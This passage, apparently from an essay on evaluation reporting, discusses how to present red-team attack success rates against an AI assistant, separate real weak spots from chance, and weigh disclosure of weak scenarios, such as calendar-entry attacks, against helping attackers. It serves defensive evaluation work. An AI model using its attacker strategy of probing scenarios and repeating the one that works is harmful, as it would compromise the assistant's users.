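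When tasks are expensive to run, even a second attempt on a random quarter of the prompts would give some evidence of how much the chance of success varies between them. The evaluator should then report the interval for the between-prompt variance, which may be wide enough to include zero.

### Tables that nobody reads, and patterns that aren't there

A table with a row for every prompt and a column for every model would be unreadable in a system card. The histogram needs only eleven numbers per model, and the per-prompt results can go in a data file for people who want to analyse them.

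A more serious worry is that readers will see patterns in noise. If every scenario had p = 16%, some would still have no successes in ten attempts and others would have four or five, and a reader might think that the assistant had strong and weak points. The last row of the histogram guards against this by showing the counts expected from chance alone, which are about 17 scenarios with no successes and almost none with six or more. The observed counts are 62 and twelve, which is evidence that the chance of success varies across scenarios. For claims about individual prompts, new attempts or shrinkage can correct for the luck that puts a prompt at the top.

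Categories can mislead in the same way. If the 100 scenarios were split at random into ten categories of ten, the standard error of each category's average would be about 9 points, and the worst category would typically show a success rate of around 30%, even though no category was truly weaker. An evaluator can avoid such false alarms by choosing the categories before the test, reporting an interval for each one, and retesting the worst category with new prompts.

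### Helping attackers

A public list of weak prompts would help attackers less if they could easily find those prompts themselves. In the sample data, an attacker who tried one scenario after another would first succeed after about six attempts, and repeating that scenario would then work about 62% of the time. If attempts are free and nobody is watching, keeping the list secret helps the developer very little. Secrecy helps more if a failed attack can lose the attacker an account or alert the target.

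Besides the histogram, which doesn't identify any prompts, evaluators can publish each prompt's results under a random code. If they keep the same codes when they test the next version of the model, customers can compare the two versions prompt by prompt. Codes offer less protection if the prompts come from a public benchmark, because an attacker could run the same prompts on a similar model and match the pattern of results to the codes.

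Keeping the text private also keeps it out of later models' training data. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent case (CAISSI is CAISI's new name). Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, some of which could serve harmful as well as legitimate purposes, and is withholding the data from the public. Scale says models are generally about 50% accurate on it and the best reach about 67%. It could also publish a histogram of each model's success rates on individual questions, based on several attempts per question.

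Some information helps both customers and attackers. If most of the twelve weak scenarios involved calendar entries, customers could protect themselves by turning off the assistant's access to the calendar, but attackers would also learn to target calendar entries. A developer could tell customers and a government tester in confidence, and publish the category once a fix is in place. If the developer can't fix the weakness soon, it has to decide whether a public warning would protect customers more than it would help attackers, and it can't decide that from the test results alone.
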